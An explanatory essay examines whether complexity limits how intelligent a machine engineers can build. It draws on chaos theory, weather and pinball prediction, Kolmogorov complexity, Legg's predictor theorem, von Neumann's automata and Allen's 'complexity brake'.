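# Does complexity limit how intelligent a machine engineers can build?

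## The claim, and what complexity means in it

Since the 1960s, some writers have expected machines to overtake people in every kind of thinking. Others expect progress to stop well short of that, and one reason they give is complexity. On this view, a more intelligent machine needs more parts and more connections among them, and past some point engineers can no longer make it work. Programmers, science-fiction writers and academic computer scientists have all made versions of this argument, but they mean rather different things by "complexity".

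Most of the machines in question are neural networks. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections, and each connection strengthens or weakens what it carries. The settings of those connections make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples and repeatedly changing its parameters slightly to reduce its errors. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and most current artificial intelligence (AI) is based on language models. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

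### The argument

Written out, the argument has three premises.

1. More intelligence needs a more complex machine.
2. Past some threshold, complex systems become chaotic, unstable or unmanageable.
3. Engineers cannot get round this by better design.

If all three hold, there is a cap on the intelligence that engineers can build.

In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) come closest to this wording. They expect greater intelligence to bring "a commensurate increase" in a system's internal complexity. They propose that beyond some threshold of complexity the system loses coherence and may collapse, and they illustrate this with a simulation. In support of the third premise, they argue that brains can reach great complexity because regulatory mechanisms keep it in check, and that AI systems have no equivalent. They conclude that current and probably next-generation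 language models may have a limit on their complexity and therefore on their abilities.

That is much narrower than the general argument, and the brain is awkward evidence for it. If regulation lets a brain work at a level of complexity that would otherwise make it fail, then there is at least one way around the threshold, and the open question is whether engineers can find that way or another.

Even people who take the argument seriously treat the other premises as uncertain. In *Emotional control* (2011), the physicist Claudius Gros called the link between intelligence and complexity "nothing more than a working hypothesis". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier questioned the third premise in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by Edge in 2000, asking whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or whether the difficulty is intrinsic. Lanier's old laptop had taken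 about an hour to index its files for searching, but a far faster laptop ten years later took all night. Part of the cause was mathematical, since the work often grows faster than the amount of data. But disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of moving data to and from the disk, old code had accumulated, and programmers in a hurry had left problems for their successors. Better design could fix some of that. Lanier offered only "metaphorical support" for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic, drawn from the slowness of biological evolution.

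The second premise makes several claims. A deterministic system is chaotic, in the technical sense, if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A system is unstable if it tends to move away from its resting state after a small disturbance. Chaos and instability are properties of the machine, but whether it is "unmanageable" also depends on the people in charge of it, so a system that is unmanageable for one team can be routine for another.

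### Three different conclusions

People who accept some version of the premises draw at least three conclusions from them, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A hard ceiling is a level of complexity beyond which no working system can be built at any price. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2007) imagined a world that had reached one. Software projects that try to exploit better hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures and the projects have to be abandoned. Demand for faster chips then collapses because nobody can use them. Vinge did not expect this, and still thought machines beyond human intelligence were the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But his scenario helps make the idea of a ceiling testable. One abandoned project is weak evidence, since the design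 may have been bad. Stronger evidence would be a series of well-funded attempts, using different designs, that all fail at about the same level of complexity even when given more money. A single working system above that level would show that any ceiling must be higher.

The weaker claim is that each addition to a complex system takes more effort than the last. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, suggested that the greatest possible effectiveness of software (E) may grow only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware (H), so that E = k log H. If one step up in effectiveness takes ten times the hardware, the next equal step takes ten times as much again, or a hundred times the original. Effectiveness would then grow very slowly, but it would have no ceiling, because a logarithm never stops growing. Evidence for the weaker claim would be measurements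 showing that equal improvements continue but each takes more effort than the last.

Rising costs are easy to mistake for a limit, because on a fixed budget they look like a plateau. Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026) suggest in the journal version of their paper that greater complexity may bring "performance plateaus or instability". These are separate outcomes, because more spending might end a plateau but make an unstable system worse.

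Loss of control is the claim that a system works but its builders can no longer predict, correct or direct it well enough. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) applies the ideas of the management theorist Stafford Beer to AI. Beer held that an organisation is viable only if its capacity to control matches the disturbances it faces. The paper treats it as plausible that some leading AI systems are already nearing general intelligence in limited domains while the organisations behind them are not viable in Beer's sense. Evidence for loss of control would be a system that does its job even though its builders' forecasts of its behaviour fail or their corrections don't work. Because such a system has to work, every good example of lost control is also an example of engineers building past the point where complexity was supposed to stop them.

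Gros separates building from understanding in a similar way. A mind, Gros speculates, may always be too simple to understand its own architecture. Even so, people could still arrive at a machine of human level by trial and error, for instance with programs that imitate evolution. (The "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, is a claim about the pace of understanding too.)

### Four meanings of one word

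Specialists have no agreed measure of complexity and have mostly stopped looking for a single one. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) argue in *Measuring complexity* that no single number can capture it, because complex systems share a loose collection of features and any measure picks out one of them. The argument that complexity limits how intelligent a machine engineers can build conflates at least four meanings of the word: the number of parts, the length of the system's description, how much the parts depend on one another (coupling), and how hard the system is for a human reader to understand.

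Three objects show how much these differ: a car engine, a pure crystal of table salt weighing a millionth of a gram, and a string of random ones and zeros the same length as the computer file of the engine's design drawings.

| Meaning of complexity | Most complex | In between | Least complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Crystal | Random string | Engine |
| Description length | Random string | Engine | Crystal |
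| Coupling, counted in links | Crystal | Engine | Random string |
| Difficulty for a human reader | Engine | Crystal | Random string |

Counting parts is the oldest and crudest way to measure complexity. The crystal has about twenty million billion atoms, the string has millions of digits and the engine has perhaps a few thousand components, so this method ranks the engine as the least complex. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (Standish, 2008) raises the same objection with a pile of sand, which has vastly more parts than a car but is plainly simpler. Counting only distinct kinds of part does not solve the problem, because a shopping list and a play by Shakespeare use the same 26 letters.

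The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Repetition makes descriptions shorter. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) reduced a patterned grid of 64 letters to 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur. A salt crystal is almost entirely repetition. Sagan, in *Can We Know the Universe?*, estimated that about 10 bits of information would specify the position of every atom in a pure crystal. A full program would also have to state the crystal's size and spacing, but it would still be tiny. The program for the engine has to include its drawings, though these can be compressed because parts such as the pistons are alike. No program for the random string is much shorter than one that simply prints it out, so the string is the most complex by this measure.

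Theorists have tried to repair the measure because it rates a string of coin tosses as highly complex, and hardly anyone who worries about complex machines has that kind of complexity in mind. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) proves that random strings score low on it. Crystals also score low because they have so few regularities to describe, and the engine scores higher than both. This definition requires a judgement about which features are regular and which are accidental.

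Coupling is how many parts of a system affect one another, and how strongly and quickly. The digits of a random string do not affect one another. Each atom in a salt crystal pulls on six nearest neighbours, so the crystal has far more links than any engine. But removing one atom hardly changes the crystal, whereas a snapped timing belt can ruin an engine in a second or so. Counting links does not capture this difference, so anyone who claims that coupling is dangerous has to specify which links matter.

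Simon's example of a building shows why the arrangement of links matters as much as their number. The outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room is a module, a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the system. Simon showed that in such a system each module behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the average effect of the others. An engineer can therefore add many parts while adding very little coupling between modules.

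In the last meaning, complexity depends on the people trying to understand a system. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) describes it as a quality of systems that people find hard to understand, which depends on how they interpret what they see. An engine ranks high because it takes months to learn, while a crystal ranks low because it has only one rule, and a random string ranks low because it has nothing in it to learn. Neural networks rank very high. Susnjak and colleagues note that developers train language models only to predict the next word, and that abilities such as reasoning arise from the interplay of the whole network without anyone teaching them explicitly. If complexity in this sense has a threshold, it moves whenever people get better tools for understanding systems.

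The argument for a cap works only if "complexity" means the same thing throughout, and its meaning tends to shift. "More intelligence needs more complexity" is most convincing when complexity means the number of parts, since developers have in fact made networks larger. Instability depends on how the parts are coupled, and "unmanageable" refers to whether people can understand the system. Nothing yet shows that these three are connected. Susnjak and colleagues connect them by using scores on ability tests as a stand-in for complexity, which makes the first premise true by definition and leaves it untested. The link between complexity and breakdown also needs its own evidence, because Wiesner and Ladyman list robustness and modularity, along with nonlinearity, among the things that complexity can produce.

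### Hard problems are a separate matter

Computational complexity is a property of problems, not a fifth meaning of complexity. It describes how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Standish compares a printed almanac of tides with Newton's laws applied to the Earth, Moon and Sun. Both contain the same information, but a sailor wants the almanac because working out the tides from the laws takes so long.

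The work needed to solve some problems grows explosively as they get larger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and twenty allow about 61 million billion. Some writers infer that AI can never become very powerful, since it will face the same limits as everyone else. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, sets out this inference in eight steps. The argument is that most tasks that matter are hard in this sense, and that hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes. The best agent will therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, earn only slightly more from doing so, and gain little in the long run. The same reasoning is then applied to all AIs together.

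Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument. The theorems about hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Programs have solved the traveling salesman problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need to see well. Small advantages also add up. By Gwern's calculation, the leading chess program of 2016 would take about 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Software is also easy to copy, so a million copies can share a modest advantage. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that such limits would apply to human brains too. A machine therefore needs only better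 rules of thumb than people have in order to outdo them.

Gwern concedes diminishing returns. A cat has roughly eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever. Even so, humans, whose brains have 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, ended up in control of the planet. This does not prove that AI will be powerful, but it shows that hardness theorems alone cannot settle the question.

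The most instructive exchange is with the novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, who supposes that designing intelligence gets harder with the square of the intelligence wanted. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The successor would manage a further 19%, the square root of 1.41 being about 1.19, and so on. Multiply the gains and the total is 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which comes to 2. Improvement stops at a doubling. (Gwern answers an earlier version, in which the successor was only 70% as intelligent as its designer, by remarking that the AI could do better by copying itself. The revised figures escape that reply.)

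Gwern's other objection, that the model holds resources fixed, still applies to them. The same square law implies only that twice the intelligence takes four times the work. It sets no finite limit, so Naam's ceiling appears only because the work rises while resources stay fixed.

Extra resources do not help with every task. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes tasks with a provably low limit on performance, however intelligent the machine. Its main examples are forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather.

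## What chaos is and what it limits

In a chaotic system, a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, the motion stays within bounds without settling into a repeating cycle, and tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A gap of δ₀ between two starting states becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. The number λ (lambda), called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the gap grows, and it is positive in a chaotic system. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2016) explains that λ is a property of the system and does not depend on how well anyone can measure the starting state.

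In a bounded system, a small error can grow exponentially while the range of possible states does not. Eventually the error is as large as the range, and the forecast is no better than a guess. Without bounds, exponential growth need not prevent prediction. Two savings accounts that start a pound apart and earn 5% a year also drift apart exponentially, but the gap remains the same percentage of the balance, so anyone can forecast either account for decades.

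One line of arithmetic can produce chaos. The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. After eight steps, a starting value of 0.3 becomes 0.448, while 0.301 becomes 0.719. The map's Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so on average an error doubles at each step. Eight doublings turn the initial gap of 0.001 into 0.256, close to the actual gap of 0.271.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

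Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state to within δ₀ and can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is good until the error reaches the tolerance, which happens when δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because the starting error is inside the logarithm, measuring ten times more accurately adds the same amount to the horizon (about 2.3/λ) however good the measurements already were. For the logistic map, each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 steps. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) derives this figure for computer calculations. Ordinary software stores about 16 digits, which is enough for some 50 steps. Reaching 100 steps would take about 32 digits, or ten million billion times the precision.

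The research group AI Impacts analyzed a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, at least L = 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit its curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle to 2d/R. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart, so each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five.

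An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m in the ball's starting position, about the width of an atom, grows 244 million times in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. By then, a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it completely. Nobody can start with a much smaller error, as AI Impacts points out, because in quantum mechanics determining the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. More intelligence would not help either, since the geometry is easy. Better engineering helps only a little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows predictions about three bounces ahead, and making it a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine bounces.

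### The weather

How far ahead weather can be forecast is less settled. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and the familiar two-week limit comes from extrapolating that result. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, recount this history and cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

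The formula for T may even overestimate how far ahead we can predict. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* warns that in turbulence and similar systems the horizon may have no relation to λ. Errors in small gusts and eddies grow much faster than errors in the positions of whole storms. As measurement improves, the remaining errors are at smaller scales, where they grow faster, so each improvement adds less time than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain would never reach four days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it would put a fixed limit on how far ahead we can forecast.

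Within that limit, AI has made forecasts better. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of past weather, now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. Two of the AI models examined in the paper made forecasts that were useful, by the usual test, for about nine days. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the AI system's medium-range errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, according to the centre's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

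AI does worse in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ensembles, which are batches of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and found ECMWF's uncorrected physics ensemble substantially better than its AI ensemble at every forecast range studied. AI models have also been weak at forecasting unprecedented extremes, though *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found several of them more accurate than ECMWF's uncorrected physics ensemble at every range.

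A simpler picture of the atmosphere can give a longer forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace much of the AI models' accuracy to training data that omit small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns without inheriting their rapidly growing errors. One version of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, moves 24 hours at a time, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time was useful for only 2.0 days, though it also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives its mistakes more chances to build up.

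Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit may be wrong. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted the starting states of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted to 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find those starting states, and nobody has a way to find them in advance. The adjustments also reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model, so some of them must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

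### What chaos is not

A chaotic system started twice from exactly the same state will do exactly the same thing both times, even though its behavior looks random. Caprara and Vulpiani illustrate this with a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step brings forward a digit that was previously too small to matter. Someone who knows only the first 20 digits knows nothing useful about the number after 20 steps. The resulting sequence can look like a series of coin tosses.

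Chaos also differs from instability. A pencil balanced on its point is unstable because the slightest push tips it over, but once it has fallen, it lies on the table and is easy to predict. Chaotic motion never settles into a steady pattern, yet it stays within limits. A forecaster cannot say whether it will rain in London a month from now, but can be sure that the temperature will not be 200 degrees.

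Adding parts to a machine does not by itself make it chaotic, because chaos depends on whether the parts amplify errors or damp them. The logistic map can be chaotic with only one variable. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, is chaotic when it swings hard enough. The Solar System is chaotic too, but errors in predicting it grow so slowly that astronomers can calculate the planets' orbits tens of millions of years ahead. A working processor has billions of transistors, but its electronics are not chaotic, because each circuit restores its output to a clean high or low voltage and small disturbances die out.

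### Prediction and skill

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, explains how the prediction horizon puts low limits on performance. Even a mind with unlimited thinking power and memory could never know a starting state perfectly, so it could not forecast a chaotic system far past its horizon, and many skills depend on forecasting. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and computers have shown how far people are from perfect chess. In pinball, though, no intelligence could plan a shot that bounces more than a few times.

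The part about forecasting is sound, but the limit on forecasting doesn't limit how well someone can play. Gwern, quoted in the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, pointed out that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they get tired. The AI Impacts essay explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the board where it bounces unpredictably. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the best possible score from the 12-bounce limit.

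A commenter on the AI Impacts essay made a related objection, that "not omniscient" and "not much better than humans" are different claims. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each working at a hundred times human speed, would still not be omniscient. AI Impacts partly agrees, saying that intelligence gives "some advantage even when there is chaos".

Chaos has left room to improve on experts' hurricane forecasts, which are a fair test because people and machines face the same atmosphere. A team at the University at Albany checked a Google model against 385 tropical cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the model beat the US government's official models at every range from one to five days and matched professional forecasters beyond one day, though it tended to underestimate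 how strong storms would become. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reported in September that Google's model had so far beaten even the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm tracks that year.

### Steering and statistics

Controlling a chaotic system takes much less foresight than forecasting it. If a device measures the system and corrects it at short intervals, errors don't have time to grow large. Suppose a device could locate the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, the device would cut it back to a tenth, and this could continue indefinitely. The device could therefore keep the ball on course through its hundredth bounce, even though nobody could predict that bounce from the launch.

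A commenter on the pinball essay described a trade-off in which a controller that acts very fast can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions. The commenter's example is a fusion reactor, where high-speed controls hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measuring them. For example, shaking the pivot of a pendulum fast enough keeps it balanced upside down.

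Controlling a chaotic system takes continual corrections that are strong enough to keep it on course. Once they stop, the system soon departs from the controller's plan. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, but only with inputs that change daily. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped for far more from computers: "Stable regions we can predict. Unstable regions we can control." Nobody yet steers hurricanes, and Caprara and Vulpiani say flatly that von Neumann was wrong.

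Statistics often remain predictable after individual events become unpredictable. Under the doubling rule, almost any initial spread of values soon evens out between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the starting value only roughly can't predict the thousandth value, but can say that it has a one in ten chance of being below 0.1. Weather forecasters use the same idea when they estimate the odds of a cold week instead of the temperature on a particular day. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a machine-learning forecast issued on 20 November 2025 predicted a severe cold spell in the eastern United States in mid-December, which ECMWF's physics model missed even after statistical correction. Predicting statistics does not always work, because in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

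### Chaos inside the machine

Pinball and weather are chaotic, which limits how well any mind can predict them. The second premise of the argument for a cap on machine intelligence is that complex systems turn chaotic. This supports a cap only if the machine itself becomes chaotic as it grows and the chaos stops it from working. The AI Impacts argument supports neither condition, since an orderly computer would face the same 12-bounce limit as a chaotic one when predicting pinball.

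Chaos inside a digital machine would also be easier to study than chaos in the atmosphere. Angelidis and colleagues got past the prediction horizon of the logistic map by converting it into a related map that they could calculate in exact fractions, which was possible because they chose the starting number themselves. Engineers can likewise save the complete state of a program and run it again, which no one can do with the weather. The result will be the same as long as the hardware performs its calculations in the same order.

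Some internal chaos seems compatible with intelligence, since brains think despite chaos in some of their parts. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors typically growing severalfold within seconds, and suspects that some of what brains do depends on this chaos. If so, simulating a particular brain may be extremely hard or impossible, and AI Impacts takes this as a reason to think that human-level AI could be harder to build than expected. The commenter who imagined ten trillion clever people doubted this, arguing that a random-number generator could contribute anything useful that chaos does.

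## Must an intelligent machine be complex, and must its builders understand it?

The best mathematical support for the first premise, that more intelligence requires a more complex machine, comes from the theory of prediction. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that a program able to learn a wide enough range of patterns cannot be short. How far this result applies to real machines depends on the theorem's conditions.

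### A theorem about predictors

Legg considers endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Legg sets no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data. He proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must have a description length of at least n bits, minus a constant that does not depend on n.

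The proof shows that for any predictor, we can build a sequence in which it guesses every digit wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after reading the digits before it. If the predictor always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111…, and if it starts with 0 and then repeats the last digit it read, the sequence is 101010….

The program that generates such a sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its output, so the sequence's description length exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a description length up to n, then this sequence, which it cannot learn, must have a description longer than n. The predictor's own description therefore cannot be much shorter than n. Guessing at random does not help, because the sequence can always be built from whichever digit the predictor is less likely to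 pick, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor for level n that stores one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until that many of them have produced enough digits, and predicts the next digit using the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. For n = 1,000, storing the count takes about 1,020 bits, and the rest of the predictor is the same size for every n.

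The second result is that mathematicians cannot prove how good such predictors are. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express the statement "this predictor learns every sequence up to level n", there is some level m above which no true statement of that kind can be proved. If such proofs existed, a short program could search all possible proofs in order and print the first predictor certified for level n. The program would need only some fixed code and the number n, which takes 20 bits to write down when n = 1,000,000. The predictor would then have a description only slightly longer than a constant, but the first theorem requires about a million bits.

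Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. A thousand bits is about one sentence of ordinary text, so the limit applies even at low complexity. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", in which people try designs and see what works. The limit applies only to proof, so engineers can still build and use a predictor without proving that it learns every sequence up to some level of complexity. Most software already runs without any formal proof.

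### What the theorem means for engineers

The theorem supports the first premise only if complexity means description length, one of its four meanings. It sets no minimum for coupling, the kind of complexity that matters for instability, and a longer program need not be less stable. A predictor for sequences twice as complex has to be only about twice as long, and a cheap one-terabyte drive holds eight trillion bits.

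The word "every" also matters, because a simple predictor can learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. For example, if a sequence consists of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be wrong about half a billion times and then never again. Another short program can learn any repeating pattern, however long.

Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Only sequences that keep needing at least that many steps can require a long predictor. A supercomputer running a billion billion steps per second would take about 40,000 years to complete 2¹⁰⁰ steps for the hundredth digit, so no practical computer could generate much of such a sequence.

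That short predictor is useless in practice, though, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps before each guess. Legg points out that similar theorems hold when the measure of complexity includes running time, so a predictor that has to answer quickly can't avoid the bound this way. A machine can do without built-in information only if it has a vast amount of time to search for it. The same limits apply to programs that learn which actions earn rewards, because they have to predict the result of each action.

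### The learning procedure and what it learns

Legg's theorem is about a predictor's complexity before it has read any digits, so what it learns from the data afterwards does not count. In a modern AI system, the equivalent of this untaught predictor is the training procedure, not the trained network. People who call AI systems complex usually mean the network, but engineers write only the procedure.

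Biology has a similar division between the genome and the brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Recording even one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds, so the genome cannot specify each connection. It has to be a set of rules for growing and adjusting a brain, with experience and chance settling most of the details. Many of those details may not matter, in which case the useful complexity of a brain is much lower than we would estimate from its number of synapses.

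The gap is even wider in AI. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a language model in about 600 lines of code, though it relies on large general-purpose libraries for the arithmetic. It can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, a network with 124 million parameters. Changing a few settings in the same code produces a network more than ten times as large.

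The leading American companies do not publish the size of their current models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill two terabytes. Training software for that scale is much longer than nanoGPT because it has to divide the work among thousands of chips. Even a million lines of it, at 40 characters a line, would take up one fifty-thousandth of the space the parameters do.

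Nearly all the rest comes from the training data. Anyone who had the training program, the data and the random starting values could in principle repeat the training and get the same parameters. The network's description length therefore can't be much greater than that of all three combined, and the data are by far the largest. Millions of people wrote the text that makes up most of the data, without designing any of it as part of a machine.

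This weakens the third premise, that engineers cannot find a design that avoids the problem. Even if a more intelligent network needs a longer description, the extra length can come from more data and computation, which engineers can buy, while their own design hardly changes. Ramez Naam's model, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, omits this possibility. Large networks could still fail in training for other reasons, but experiments would have to show this, because it does not follow from their description length.

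### Can a builder make something more complex than itself?

Living things do not become simpler with each generation. Yet a machine that makes another machine seems to need the full plans of its product as well as the equipment to carry them out, which would suggest that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. John von Neumann took up this puzzle in the 1940s.

Von Neumann proposed that there is a critical level of complexity below which automata (self-operating machines) can build only simpler automata, and above which they can, if suitably arranged, build more complex ones. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes him calling this a "completely decisive property of complexity". It is almost the reverse of the idea that complexity brings a ceiling, because the limit von Neumann describes applies to machines that are too simple.

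Von Neumann also sketched a machine above the threshold. One part, the constructor, reads a set of instructions and builds whatever they describe. A second part copies the instructions, and a third controls the other two and puts the copy inside the new machine. Given instructions for itself, the machine reproduces, and if the instructions also describe an extra device, the new machine has that device even though the original lacks it. The constructor doesn't need to contain plans for everything it might build, because it reads them from the separate instructions.

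The extra instructions still need a source. In living things, random mutations supply them and natural selection discards most of them. Von Neumann's threshold is also hard to apply to actual machines, because he gave no figure for it and admitted that his notion of complication was vague.

If complexity means description length, a different argument seems to rule out such growth. When a program runs with no input and no source of true randomness, the original program remains a description of whatever it turns into, so the description length cannot increase. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) illustrates this with a simulated tournament among 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth. The winner might have a very intricate biology, but its description length would be no greater than that of the program that ran the tournament.

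Some people conclude that a closed AI could never improve itself. Their argument also relies on a theorem about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. A program that solves it for every program up to a certain length must itself be at least about that long, much as a predictor must be about as long as the sequences it can learn. They argue that a closed program cannot get longer in this sense, so it cannot come to solve more cases.

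Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replies that this does not follow. The theorem gives the minimum complexity a solver needs, but a program can have that much complexity without being any good. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits" would increase a program's description length without making it any better at mathematics. Real programs are also nowhere near the limit, so they could improve enormously without getting longer. Yudkowsky would "drop dead of shock" if a simple computer with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for every such computer with up to 50 states.

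AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, came close to showing this in practice in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and random parameters, and after nine hours of training on games against itself, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Apart from the random numbers it drew, its description length hardly changed during training.

A more capable system can have a shorter description than a less capable one. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which a vast civilisation evolves. The civilisation as a whole would be much better at mathematics than a single human brain, yet its description length is only 400 bits. The brain's is far greater, because picking out one particular brain among all the possible ones takes so much information.

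In the comments on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post about a later version of the argument, one reader objects that if nothing could build or become anything more complex than itself, evolution could not have happened and children could not learn. Another reader notes that an intelligent system can hand over some of its thinking to external devices. AI developers bring in data from the whole world rather than working as closed systems, so description length places no useful limit on what they can build.

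### The complexity brake

Even if builders can make something more complex than themselves, they might have to understand intelligence first. In 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that this would hold AI back. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had forecast a "singularity", a runaway advance in machine intelligence, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps:

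1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. There are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in detail by 2045. They have barely started, and brain science advances irregularly, through discoveries nobody can schedule. It also faces a "complexity brake": the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level is.
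4. Duplicating a brain by 2045 is unlikely too, because even a perfect scan is no use without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.
5. So is creating an equivalent from scratch. AI research is far from doing so and is not speeding up exponentially, and the complexity brake operates there as well.

The brake is a version of the rising-cost claim. It accepts that human-level AI may eventually arrive and denies only that this will happen by a certain date. In 2015, AI Impacts judged that the argument's claims about the pace of progress had too little support to be evaluated.

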